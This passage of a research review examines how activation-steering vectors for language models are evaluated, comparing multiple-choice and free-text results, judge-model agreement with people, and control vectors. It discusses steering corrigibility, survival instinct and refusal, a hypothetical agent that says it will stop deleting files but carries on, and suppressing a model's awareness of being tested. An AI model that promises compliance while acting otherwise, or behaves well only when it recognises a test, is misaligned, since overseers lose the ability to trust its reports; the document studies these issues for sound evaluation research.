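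In an early example, Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat with a corrigibility vector while its system prompt told it never to let people change it or its goals. They asked it to authorise a change that would make its tone more formal. When the prompt listed the two possible answers, the steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" and added that it needed to communicate better. When they left out the list, it declined, replying that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization".

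The example shows that the format can matter, but not how often it does. Each reply was a single random sample, and Pres and colleagues' example about the new car suggests another sample might have given the opposite result. The second reply is also hard to classify. The model didn't give the consent it was asked for, but saying it needs authorisation isn't clearly a refusal to let people control it.

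### Published vectors on two Llama 2 models

Gao and colleagues ran a much larger test with CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy. They reproduced the published vectors on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and scored up to 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour. Both models also answered 153 open prompts with the vector added, subtracted and left out, which gave 918 replies. Three judge models rated each reply from 0 to 10 for the target behaviour, and Gao and colleagues used the median. These ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180 replies.

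Averaged over both models, the vectors raised the free-text rating by 1.60 points for hallucination and 1.11 for sycophancy, and lowered it by 0.13 for refusal. On multiple choice, the hallucination and refusal vectors both raised the likelihood margin by about 3.3, enough to multiply the odds of the target answer by more than 25, while the sycophancy vector lowered it by 0.48. A researcher who screened vectors by multiple choice would therefore have kept the refusal vector, which had no clear effect on free text, and rejected the sycophancy vector, which raised the free-text rating.

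The results for each model agree even less:

| Behaviour | Model | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in free-text rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
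| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

Only the hallucination vector in the 13B model had a clear positive effect in both formats. (The two hallucination ratings average 1.5, slightly less than the 1.60 that Gao and colleagues report for both models together.)

Gao and colleagues used a coefficient of 2 for free text and only 1 for multiple choice, so weak steering doesn't explain the failure on refusal. When they swapped the answer letters here, the multiple-choice effects for hallucination and refusal stayed at 0.94 to 1.10 times their original size, so a bias towards one letter doesn't explain it either. Such a bias did account for most of the effect in their relabelling experiment.

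A more mundane explanation is that the refusal ratings had no room to rise. For one judge, GPT-5.1, the average change was 0.00 with an interval of zero width, so almost every reply must have received the same rating with and without the vector. This would happen if nearly all the replies were already at one end of the scale. In that case, the free-text test would be weak evidence about whether the vector can cause refusals on other prompts.

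### Four models steered in both directions

Raj tested the same three behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each vector's layer and dose came from multiple-choice tests, with a limit on how much accuracy the model could lose on three general benchmarks. Raj then fixed these settings and had each model answer 24 open prompts per behaviour under negative steering, no steering and positive steering. A judge model rated the replies from 0 to 4 without knowing which model or setting had produced them:

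| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose under positive steering and fell under negative steering, with larger changes on prompts about language research than on political ones. Refusal fell under negative steering but didn't rise under positive steering, although an average of 2.62 out of 4 left room for an increase. Hallucination rose slightly whether Raj added the vector or subtracted it. This may be because steering in either direction makes a model less accurate, whatever the vector represents.

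Overfitting to the tuning questions is unlikely to explain the weaker results in free text. Across the seven behaviours in Raj's study, the chosen settings raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the tuning questions and 12.4 on new ones. On 150 two-choice questions from a different dataset, TruthfulQA, the hallucination vectors moved the answers as intended in seven of the eight combinations of model and direction, by 3.5 to 9.2 points. The vectors therefore generalised better to new multiple-choice questions than to free text.

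When a reply reached the initial limit of 2,056 tokens, Raj reran it with a limit of 4,096, and 12 steered replies still didn't finish. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, with seven among its 24 replies under negative refusal steering and five among its 24 under positive hallucination steering. Raj removed these prompts from all three conditions before the rating, which keeps the comparison between conditions fair but leaves some of the worst effects of steering out of the averages.

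The small differences for refusal and hallucination deserve little weight, because Raj used 24 prompts per model and didn't check the judge against human ratings. The lack of a clear rise in refusal is more informative, since Gao and colleagues found the same with other judges and mostly different models.

### Where the two formats agree

Panickssery and colleagues reported a more favourable result when they introduced CAA. They turned held-out multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones by deleting the options, and found that steering shifted GPT-4's ratings of the replies as well as the multiple-choice answer probabilities.

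Im and Li used the same procedure to compare several kinds of steering vector in Llama 2 7B Chat, all added to the residual stream at layer 13. One was the mean difference used in CAA, another was the weights of a trained classifier, and two came from principal components. In multiple choice, the mean difference worked best for all seven behaviours. In free text, it produced the largest gap between positive and negative steering for four behaviours and came second to the classifier for the other three. The ranking of methods largely held across formats, which Im and Li take as a sign that their findings generalise.

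Im and Li built separate vectors for free text, using questions followed by full answers instead of answer letters. So their results can show that a method that works well in one format tends to work well in the other, but not that a given vector works in both.

The size of the effect on each behaviour didn't carry over either. Each cell here gives the result under negative and then positive steering, with one-boxing referring to a puzzle about a near-perfect predictor:

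| Behaviour | Target letter's probability, mean difference | Free-text rating, mean difference | Free-text rating, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 23% → 88% | 9.60 → 10.00 | 10.00 → 10.00 |
| Corrigibility | 24% → 86% | 4.76 → 7.04 | 0.24 → 7.82 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 14% → 69% | 0.28 → 0.50 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
| Self-awareness | 14% → 65% | 8.40 → 9.16 | 9.00 → 9.00 |
| Survival instinct | 22% → 62% | 4.41 → 5.30 | 4.52 → 5.98 |
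| Wealth seeking | 28% → 64% | 8.46 → 8.90 | 6.86 → 9.38 |
| One-boxing | 32% → 65% | 5.58 → 8.24 | 7.30 → 7.39 |

Of the seven behaviours, steering with the mean difference had the smallest effect on one-boxing in multiple choice and the largest in free text. The rank correlation between the multiple-choice and free-text effects across behaviours is −0.46. Seven behaviours are far too few to establish a negative relationship, but they don't support a positive one. Differences in steering strength may explain part of the mismatch. Im and Li tuned the multiple-choice coefficient separately for each direction, up to 3, but used a coefficient of 1 in both directions for free text.

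The 0.4-point difference in refusal probably understates how much steering changed the text. The principal-component vectors had a length of only 1 and barely changed the ratings in either direction, so the refusal ratings of about 4.5 with these vectors are probably close to the unsteered model's. If so, the mean difference raised refusal by about five points whether Im and Li added or subtracted it. Like Raj's hallucination result, this would be a large change in the text that doesn't follow the sign of the vector, and comparing only positive with negative steering would miss it.

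### TruthfulQA with and without answer options

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, tested eight steering methods on the free-text and multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-9B-IT. For free text, they multiplied the share of truthful replies by the share of informative ones, so that a model couldn't score well by declining to answer. For multiple choice, they paired the best correct answer with the best incorrect one and counted how often the correct answer's letter had the higher logit.

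All eight methods improved both the free-text and multiple-choice scores in both models, but the size of the improvement was less consistent between formats. In Gemma, CAA raised the free-text score from 67.5 to 79.3, but multiple-choice accuracy only from 83.5% to 84.0%. In Llama, it raised the free-text score from 46.1 to 76.8 and multiple-choice accuracy from 72.0% to 81.5%.

The rank correlation between multiple-choice and free-text scores across the eight methods is 0.43 in Llama and 0.46 in Gemma. The best method in multiple choice, which steers the queries that attention heads use to select earlier tokens, ranked fifth in free text in Llama and fourth in Gemma. Like Im and Li, Luo and colleagues built separate vectors for multiple choice and tuned the strength for each format. Even with that advantage, choosing the method with the best multiple-choice score would have missed the best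 one for free text in both models.

The conflict is sharper in *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which steers diffusion language models. These models start with a reply of blanks and fill it in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to compute a new steering vector at each step. The training raised the probability of the correct tokens in partly filled-in answers and penalised vectors that were long compared with the activations.

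They then tested the method in LLaDA-8B-Instruct with and without this penalty:

| TruthfulQA score, % | Unsteered | Steered with penalty | Steered without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MC1) | 22.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
| Truthful replies | 49.2 | 57.4 | 11.5 |
| Informative replies | 82.0 | 89.3 | 10.7 |

MC1 is the share of questions on which the correct answer gets the highest score. Without the penalty, steering kept about two thirds of its multiple-choice gain, but the share of truthful replies fell to less than a quarter of its unsteered level. The most likely reason is that the vectors grew so long that the model could no longer write usable answers, though it could still rank answers it was given. Zhang and colleagues call this a trade-off between matching answers and generating them well.

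Multiple-choice and free-text results can move in opposite directions even without steering. When Zhang and colleagues added worked examples to LLaDA's prompt, its multiple-choice score (MC1) rose by 8.2 points, but the share of its free-text replies that were truthful fell by 4.1 points.

### When the test supplies the correct answer

Research on knowledge editing has had a similar problem. Knowledge editing changes a model's answer to a factual question, usually by altering weights instead of activations. Many evaluations used teacher forcing, in which the researcher supplies the correct answer up to each token and checks whether the model predicts that token. An early mistake then can't affect later tokens, and the model doesn't have to end the answer itself.

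*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing, in which the model is given the correct preceding tokens during evaluation, with letting edited models decode freely. Under more realistic conditions, the editing methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases, although earlier work had reported more than 96%. Teacher forcing was the most serious of several causes of this gap.

Teacher forcing can inflate a score. If a model predicts each token of a five-token answer correctly 90% of the time when the previous tokens are right, it scores 90% with teacher forcing. But it writes the whole answer correctly only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and it may then go on to contradict that answer. Measuring steering by the likelihood of a prewritten continuation has the same weakness.

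### Agreements and disagreements by study

| Study | Behaviour | Multiple-choice verdict | Free-text verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pres and colleagues | Corrigibility | Consents | Declines (one sample each) |
| Gao and colleagues | Hallucination | Large gain | Gain, clear only in the 13B model |
| Gao and colleagues | Refusal | Large gain | No clear change |
| Gao and colleagues | Sycophancy | No gain | Gain, clear only in the 7B model |
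| Raj | Sycophancy | Mostly follows the vector* | Follows the vector |
| Raj | Refusal | Mostly follows the vector* | Falls, but doesn't rise |
| Raj | Hallucination | Mostly follows the vector* | Rises in both directions |
| Im and Li | Seven behaviours | Mean difference best for all seven | Mean difference best for four |
| Luo and colleagues | Truthfulness | All eight methods help | All eight methods help |
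| Zhang and colleagues, no penalty | Truthfulness | Large gain | Large loss |

*Across all seven behaviours, 48 of Raj's 55 chosen settings had a clear effect in the intended direction on new questions.

This table doesn't show how often the two formats disagree in general, because several of the studies set out to criticise multiple-choice evaluation, and the doses, prompts and sometimes the vectors differ between formats. But the multiple-choice tests missed some successes as well as indicating false ones, so requiring a higher score wouldn't solve the problem.

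### What changes when the options disappear

A two-choice score registers even a very weak preference because it excludes every reply except the two listed. In Im and Li's coordination results, the probability of the target letter rose from 14% under negative steering to 69% under positive steering, but the free-text rating never exceeded 0.5 out of 10. The multiple-choice format made the model favour one of two statements about working with other AIs, whereas in free text it could write something else, and apparently almost always did.

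Suppose a model asked for consent starts its reply with "Yes" 5% of the time, "No" 5% of the time and a hedge such as "As an AI" the other 90%. If a fifth of the hedged replies end in consent, the model consents 23% of the time. Now suppose steering changes "Yes" to 9% and "No" to 1% without affecting the hedged replies. The share of "Yes" among the direct answers rises from 50% to 90%, but overall consent rises only from 23% to 27%.

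The vector may also depend on the options. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues built vectors from activations recorded after the model had read the options and the instruction to choose one. When they used activations from the end of the scenario, just before the options, the vectors changed the option probabilities 92% less. A difference remained when both kinds of vector had the same length. Most of what made the original vectors effective therefore appeared only after the model had read the options, which a free-text prompt doesn't contain.

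Building a vector from free text avoids this dependence, but Hundia and colleagues point out that an open-ended reply has no single token that corresponds to the answer letter. They therefore compared vectors built from three different positions. A vector that works at one point in a reply may not work throughout it.

### Effects that build up over a reply

A multiple-choice score depends on a single prediction, but in free text researchers usually add the vector at every token, so a small effect can accumulate. If a reply contains ten points at which the model could flatter the user, and it does so 5% of the time at each, it flatters the user at least once in 40% of replies. If steering raises the rate at each point to 10%, that figure rises to 65%. In a multiple-choice question, a change from 5% to 10% would not change the model's preferred answer. This could be one reason why a sycophancy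 vector looks useless in multiple choice but works in free text, though no one has tested whether it explains Gao and colleagues' result.

Repeated steering should be especially effective for properties that run through a whole text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* provides some evidence for this from news summaries, where steering controlled the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. However, strong steering also lowered the quality of the summaries. Braun argues that free-text evaluations therefore need to measure coherence and unintended effects as well as the target behaviour. *Beyond Multiple Choice* did not test the same vectors on multiple-choice questions, so it cannot show whether multiple-choice results would have predicted these effects.

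Damage from steering can also accumulate over a long reply. If each token has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a one-letter answer is fine 99% of the time, but about 63% of 100-token replies go wrong somewhere. Raj's endless replies are an extreme case. A reply ends only when the model produces a special end token, and under greedy decoding this never happens if steering keeps some other token more probable at every position. A multiple-choice test can't detect this problem because it stops after one token.

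Early tokens also shape the rest of the reply. In Pres and colleagues' example, when the model was given a list of options, it began by copying an answer that gave consent, then explained why. Without the list, it began by describing itself as "just an AI", which led it to describe what it couldn't do. If a vector changes the choice between two listed answers but not this habitual opening, the rest of the reply may be much the same as without steering.

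The opening words of a reply, however, don't always determine whether the model goes on to comply. In an example from Raj, chosen for its contrast, a user asks Llama 3.1 how to avoid paying taxes. Without steering, the model declines. With the refusal vector subtracted, it still begins by saying that it can't provide the information, but then lists four ways to reduce a tax bill. A score based only on the first few words would have counted this reply as a refusal.

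## Ratings of generated text by judge models and people

Researchers who score free text have to judge each reply as a whole, because a reply can open with a refusal and then help anyway. Most use a judge model to decide whether the reply shows the target behaviour, and some ask people to check a sample. But a high rating may come from a lenient judge or from text that names the target behaviour without showing it.

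### The rating procedure

A careful evaluation goes roughly as follows:

1. Set aside prompts that played no part in building the steering vector. Use some to choose the dose and keep the rest for the final test.
2. Have the model answer each prompt with and without steering, under the same decoding rule.
3. Write a rubric that says what a reply must do to earn each score.
4. Hide the model, dose and condition from the raters, and shuffle the replies.
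5. For each prompt, subtract the unsteered reply's score from the steered reply's score, then average the differences.
6. Have people rate a sample of the same replies, also blind.

The rubric's wording determines what counts as the behaviour. For refusal, Gao and colleagues defined 0 as substantive compliance and 10 as explicitly withholding the requested help. For sycophancy, 0 meant independently challenging the user for the sake of truth, and 10 meant putting agreement ahead of truth or evidence. Their three judge models saw only the user's question and the reply.

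Choosing the dose on the final test prompts inflates the result. Suppose ten doses all have a true score of 0.50, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the highest measured score will average about 0.58. Wu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the AxBench instructions into two halves. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and 9B. They chose one dose per method using all of the ordinary English test prompts, and they acknowledge that this may make the chosen doses look somewhat too good.

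Judges can also compare two replies instead of scoring each one alone. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to climate questions towards one of four values: scientific accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. Scores for single replies were too coarse to show the shifts in emphasis, so a judge model read the steered and unsteered replies together and picked the one that emphasised a given value more. The judge compared each pair three times, with the replies in random order, and the majority verdict counted.

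### What AxBench's formula rewards

In AxBench, the judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how directly it addresses the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any part is 0, so is the overall score.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
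| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The harmonic mean gives 0 to an unreadable reply with full marks for concept and instruction, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. A method therefore can't make up for unreadable text by steering more strongly towards the concept.

Computing the score for each reply before averaging also matters. Suppose half of a model's replies express the concept but ignore the instruction (2, 0, 2), and the other half follow the instruction without expressing the concept (0, 2, 2). The average part scores are 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Scoring each reply first gives an average of 0, which is the better summary because no reply did what the researcher wanted.

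Under this formula, a reply can score highly with only a trace of the concept. If the reply is fluent and follows the instruction, going from no concept to a partial one adds 1.5 points, while going from partial to clear adds only 0.5. A method that includes a faint reference in every reply therefore averages 1.5, while one that expresses the concept clearly in 70% of replies and not at all in the rest averages 1.4.

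The overall score also doesn't show which part went wrong, since a reply that half ignores the instruction and one that half expresses the concept both get 1.5. Averaging over replies loses more information. AxBench's score of 0.894 for prompting could come from perfect marks on about 45% of replies or from 1.5 on about 60%, with zeros on the rest in either case.

Pan and colleagues' summary score has the same weakness. Their net steering effect is the share of comparisons in which the steered reply places more emphasis on the target value, minus the average share for the other three values. Correcting for the overlap between the four steering vectors raised the net effect from 5.9% to 14.0%, mostly by reducing emphasis on the other values. Their average share fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, while the target value's share rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. That reduction may be useful, but a reader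 who saw only the net effect would probably assume that the correction had mainly increased emphasis on the target value.

### How closely judges agree with people

AxBench's judge agreed only moderately with people, about as well as they agreed with each other. Wu and colleagues had five people rate 30 texts each. Different people's ratings correlated at 0.57, and the judge's correlated with people's at 0.58. If people's errors are independent, even a judge that always gave the true score would correlate at only about 0.75 (√0.57) with one person's ratings. With only 30 texts, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.78.

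Gao and colleagues found much closer agreement. Two volunteers with no part in the experiments rated 180 replies in different random orders. For the 17 replies on which they differed by at least three points out of ten, one of the study's authors, also blind, decided the final score. The final score for each of the other replies was the average of the two ratings. The volunteers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.930, and the median rating from the three judge models correlated with the final human scores at 0.927.

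The largest sample comes from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to make models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters write about concepts such as carrots in response to prompts like "Tell a story". A 32-billion-parameter model judged the texts using a rubric adapted from AxBench. The researchers divided 1,200 texts among themselves and rated them without knowing which model or method had produced them. They also rated 200 texts from a separate test of reducing toxicity.

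The judge was clearly more lenient than people when rating whether a text followed instructions. In 176 cases, nearly half of all their disagreements on this criterion, it gave a text 2 where a person gave 1. In a typical case, the model answered the prompt "Explain a belief" by defining the word "belief". Agreement is close to that on the other criteria once one allows for this mismatch, as Macocco and colleagues note, but the mismatch still affects results. Under AxBench's formula, the extra point would raise the overall score of a text with full marks for concept and fluency from 1.5 to 2.

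Few steering studies set their automatic judge a test it could fail. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo and colleagues did, fixing in advance a test in which three people rated generated text. The human ratings supported the claim that steering produced factual corrections in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but not in Qwen3-14B. The judge failed the test, with a macro-F1 of only 0.562, so Luo and colleagues treat its ratings of text from their many control vectors as descriptive and draw no firm conclusions from them.

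*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared its judge's scores with human scores for how well 432 texts expressed a concept. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which steers diffusion language models, two authors marked whether they agreed with the judge's labels for 100 texts.

| Study | Human ratings | Statistic | Agreement with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | 30 texts for each of five people | Correlation | 0.58 |
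| Gao and colleagues | 180 texts | Correlation | 0.93 |
| Macocco and colleagues, concept | 1,200 texts | Linear kappa | 0.78 |
| Macocco and colleagues, fluency | 1,200 texts | Linear kappa | 0.62 |
| Macocco and colleagues, instruction | 1,200 texts | Linear kappa | 0.46 |
| Macocco and colleagues, toxicity | 200 texts | Linear kappa | 0.86 |
| *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* | 432 texts | Quadratic kappa | 0.87 |
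| *Steering Without Breaking*, sentiment | 100 texts | Share agreed | 99% |
| *Steering Without Breaking*, fluency | 100 texts | Share agreed | 73% |
| Luo and colleagues (*STEERCHECK*) | Three raters | Macro-F1 | 0.56 |

### Why these figures don't form a ranking

The statistics in the last column measure different things, and each depends on which texts the researchers chose, so they cannot be used to rank the judges.

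Kappa compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected if their scores were paired at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Macocco and colleagues' judge matched people exactly on 84.5% of fluency scores and 83.5% of concept scores, yet kappa was much lower for fluency. Their figures imply that random pairing would have put the two scores about 0.96 points apart on concept but only 0.44 points apart on fluency, because most texts had similar fluency scores. The judge's agreement with people on fluency was therefore a smaller improvement over chance. Quadratic kappa also gives less weight to near misses than linear kappa does, counting a one-point error as a quarter of a two-point error rather than half.

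Correlations also depend on the spread of scores. Of the three behaviours Gao and colleagues tested, refusal had the most replies on which the judges' and people's scores differed by at most one point (85%), but it also had the lowest correlation (0.88) and a rank correlation of only 0.65. When most replies score near one end of the scale, small differences determine their ranking.

Mixing very different texts can also make a judge look better at fine distinctions than it is. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), a study outside steering, tested judges on whether two database entries describe the same thing. Their scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.86 to 0.92 across all pairs, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among true matches when the prompt revealed the correct label. The judges could separate matches from non-matches but couldn't rank the matches well.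 A steering judge might likewise distinguish text at zero dose from text at a high dose, but not help choose between two moderate doses.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, annotators accepted or rejected the judge's label instead of choosing their own. This makes the acceptance rate easier to inflate, because a doubtful label may seem acceptable once it has been suggested. Even so, the annotators accepted only 55% of the judge's middle scores for fluency, compared with at least 78% of the extreme ones.

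Guessing gives a macro-F1 of 0.5 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three. A macro-F1 of 0.562 could therefore be barely better than guessing or moderately informative, depending on the number of labels, but either way it would be too low for a judge whose ratings replace people's.

For steering, whether the judge and people find the same change matters more than whether they agree on individual replies. Gao and colleagues compared the changes found by each for 12 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, each based on ten prompts. The changes correlated at 0.887 and had the same sign in ten cases. This is reassuring for large effects, but less so for small ones, where a modest error can reverse the sign.

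### When averages hold but individual verdicts don't

Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat 7,200 comparisons that DeepSeek-Chat had already made. Each judge could choose the steered reply, the unsteered one or a tie. The two judges agreed on 59.2% of comparisons (kappa 0.393), and leaving out ties raised agreement to 73.0%. Many of the disagreements were opposite verdicts, so borderline ties don't explain them all.

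The best method had almost the same net steering effect under both judges (15.25% and 15.42%). Correcting for overlap helped all four kinds of vector in DeepSeek's ratings, and all but the probe directions in GPT-4o's. In a separate test, a local Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge agreed with DeepSeek on only 55.6% of comparisons, but its ratings also showed a gain from the correction, from 4.0% to 13.5%.

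Averaging can produce this result. Suppose one method truly wins 70% of comparisons and another wins 50%, and two judges each reverse a quarter of the verdicts at random. The judges will agree on only 62.5% of comparisons, but each judge's verdicts will still put the better method ahead, by about 60% to 50%. With 800 comparisons per method, each win rate has a standard error of less than 2 percentage points. With 50 comparisons, the standard error is about 7 points, and the ranking could easily reverse.

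The two judges' average scores were stable enough to identify a clear winner among the nine methods, but not to order the other eight. The rank correlation between the judges' scores for all nine is only 0.51, and steering along uncorrected probe directions came eighth according to DeepSeek and second according to GPT-4o. Pan and colleagues conclude more broadly that the judges agree closely at the level of methods.

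Changing the question had an even larger effect. Pan and colleagues chose 50 pairs of replies, one steered with the correction and one without it, and asked DeepSeek about each pair in three ways:

| The judge had to say which reply … | Preferred the corrected reply |
|---|---|
| places more emphasis on the value | 40% |
| expresses the value more strongly | 48% |
| prioritises the value more | 66% |

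Pan and colleagues balanced the sample so that neither version had an advantage, so the percentages don't show which is better. But they do show that a synonym can turn a minority into a majority. The verdicts under any two wordings matched on 46–60% of pairs. Pan and colleagues describe this as similar to the 59.2% agreement between judges, but the judges had three options, while every verdict here went to one of two replies. Chance agreement would be about 33% with three options and nearly 50% with two, so the verdicts on these pairs hardly carried over from one wording to another. However, the two replies usually placed similar emphasis on the target value, so the judge had little to detect.

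Averaging more ratings only reduces errors that are unrelated to the steering method. If a judge gives extra credit for repeating a keyword, and one method produces more repetition, that method's average score will be too high even with a large sample.

### What extra judges, people and fixed checks add

Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes. If three judges each misclassify 20% of replies independently, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4%, but it is still wrong on 20% if they all misclassify the same replies. Asking one judge three times, as Pan and colleagues did, reduces random variation and the effect of reply order but doesn't remove the judge's consistent biases.

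Gao and colleagues used three judge models from different companies, whose scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.94. All three models' scores showed that steering increased hallucination and sycophancy but not refusal. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 used every score from 0 to 10, while Gemini 3.5 Flash tended to give the values that the rubric described. A 7 from one judge may therefore not be equivalent to a 7 from another, so the same judges have to score both the steered and the unsteered replies.

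Human ratings can reveal errors that judge models share. Macocco and colleagues learned only from human ratings that their judge accepted dictionary definitions as answers, and Luo and colleagues had no other reason to distrust theirs. Human ratings are also imperfect, as the correlation of 0.57 in AxBench shows. Judges and people agree more when the behaviour is specific. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, the judge's quadratic kappa with people was 0.92 for the most narrowly defined concepts and 0.83 for the broadest.

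Deterministic checks, such as comparing an answer with a list of accepted ones, give the same result every time and leave no room for leniency. Yang and colleagues use a judge to rate whether a reply is relevant to its instruction, and a separate benchmark, IFEval, to test instructions that a program can verify. Deterministic checks also always return a score, whereas Macocco and colleagues' judge often failed to rate instruction-following on prompts designed to elicit toxic text, because of its safety training.

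But a fixed check can be consistently wrong. Khan and colleagues' search for refusal phrases, for example, missed many refusals. Many steering studies check fluency by perplexity, which is low when the text is easy for another language model to predict. Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and their judge's fluency score. Endless repetition is often easier to predict than good writing. The share of distinct words in each text, which takes one line of code to compute, correlated with fluency at 0.81. This measure worked because the steered models in their study failed mainly by repeating themselves, so it may miss subtler damage.

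### Mentioning a concept and acting on it

A model that Macocco and colleagues steered toward the target "carrot" repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Text like this gets a high concept score because it is about carrots. AxBench's formula would penalise it through the fluency score, but not a fluent reply that mentions the target where it isn't relevant.

The concept score in this kind of test is close to a measure of topic. When Macocco and colleagues replaced the judge with the cosine similarity between embeddings of the text and of the concept's name, the similarity and the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 over the 48 averages. This is no problem for carrots, since writing about carrots is the behaviour they wanted, but it would be for honesty or caution, because a model can write at length about honesty while lying.

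In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks how to get a landlord to install better insulation. With uncorrected steering towards accuracy, the model argues from cost savings. With the correction, it tells the user to take photographs and measure how well the insulation resists heat, and the judge's rating for emphasis on accuracy rises from 3 to 5 out of 5. The model wrote more about evidence and measurement, but nobody checked whether its statements became more accurate.

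The opposite error is also possible. A model that accepts a correction and changes its answer has behaved corrigibly even if it never mentions corrigibility, but a rubric based on expressions of the concept could give it 0. Scoring the behaviour itself avoids this. Gao and colleagues' refusal scale, for example, rates replies by whether they withhold help. Raj's steered reply about avoiding taxes would score low on that scale, even though it opens like a refusal.

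### What the model said and what it did

A chat model's behaviour is usually just its reply, but an agent that can run commands or edit files also acts outside its text, and its description of what it did may be false. Researchers then need separate results for the agent's messages and its actions. They can get the second from the log of its actions or, better, from the state of the system afterwards. For example, checking whether a file still exists is safer than searching the log for a command to delete it, because the command may have failed.

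Suppose an agent is deleting files and the user tells it to stop, in 100 runs with steering and 100 without:

| | Says it will stop | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 60 | 50 |
| With steering | 90 | 55 |

A judge that reads only the messages would report a gain of 30 percentage points, while the file system shows a gain of 5. In at least 35 of the steered runs, the agent promised to stop but carried on, compared with at least 10 before steering. Steering may well have made the agent more misleading, which is visible only when the messages are compared with the file system.

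Steering can change a model's actions without producing the result the researcher wanted. The steered agents in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* relied less on corrupted tool results but solved few additional problems, and Sadeghi and Becker's vector made models abstain more often but corrected few answers. Both studies could show this because they checked the answers as well as the steered behaviour.

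The distinction is especially important when researchers use a steering vector to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, to see whether it behaves well only because it expects an evaluation. If the steered model stops writing remarks such as "this looks like a test", that shows only a change in what it mentions, so the researchers also have to compare its harmful actions on the same tasks with and without the vector. If the remarks disappear and the actions stay the same, the model's good behaviour may not have depended on recognising the test, or it may still recognise the test without saying so. If harmful actions increase, the model may have been behaving well because it recognised the test, or the vector may have damaged its judgement in general.

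## Matched controls and side effects

Steering may change a model's behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the intended concept. For example, a natural test of steering against flattery uses questions where the user is wrong, so a vector that makes the model contradict everyone would pass. Almost any vector of the same size might also raise the score. To rule this out, researchers compare the steering vector with control vectors. They also measure other behaviours to find out what else the steering vector changed.

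### How to build a control vector

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length, but vectors of the same length can change a model's output by different amounts. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports an example from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At five steering strengths, a steering vector changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.019 to 0.303, while matched random vectors changed them by 0.011 to 0.181. The steering vector therefore disturbed the model 1.7 to 1.9 times as much, which alone might give it a larger effect on behaviour.

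Matching the off-target KL instead makes the comparison fairer. But a random vector is still nearly perpendicular to any direction that matters for the behaviour, so a steering vector can beat it fairly easily.

A control can also be a random mixture of the few directions along which the model's activations vary most, called the main activation subspace. Such a mixture is more like the model's normal activity than a fully random vector is.

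The strictest control repeats the construction of the steering vector with scrambled labels. For each training pair, the researcher flips a coin and, on heads, swaps the positive and negative examples. The control is then

v = (1/N) Σ εᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the original difference for pair i, and εᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. The texts, the layer and the method all stay the same, so if the steering vector does better, the labels should be the reason.

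### 960 controls for one steering vector

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo and colleagues compared a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy with 960 control vectors at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They matched all the vectors at an off-target KL of about 0.1 and measured the likelihood margin between two answers on 128 questions. The CAA vector raised the margin by 4.23 on average, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 70.

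| Control vectors (320 of each) | Effect that 5% of controls exceeded | Controls above 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Cosine with CAA vector of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
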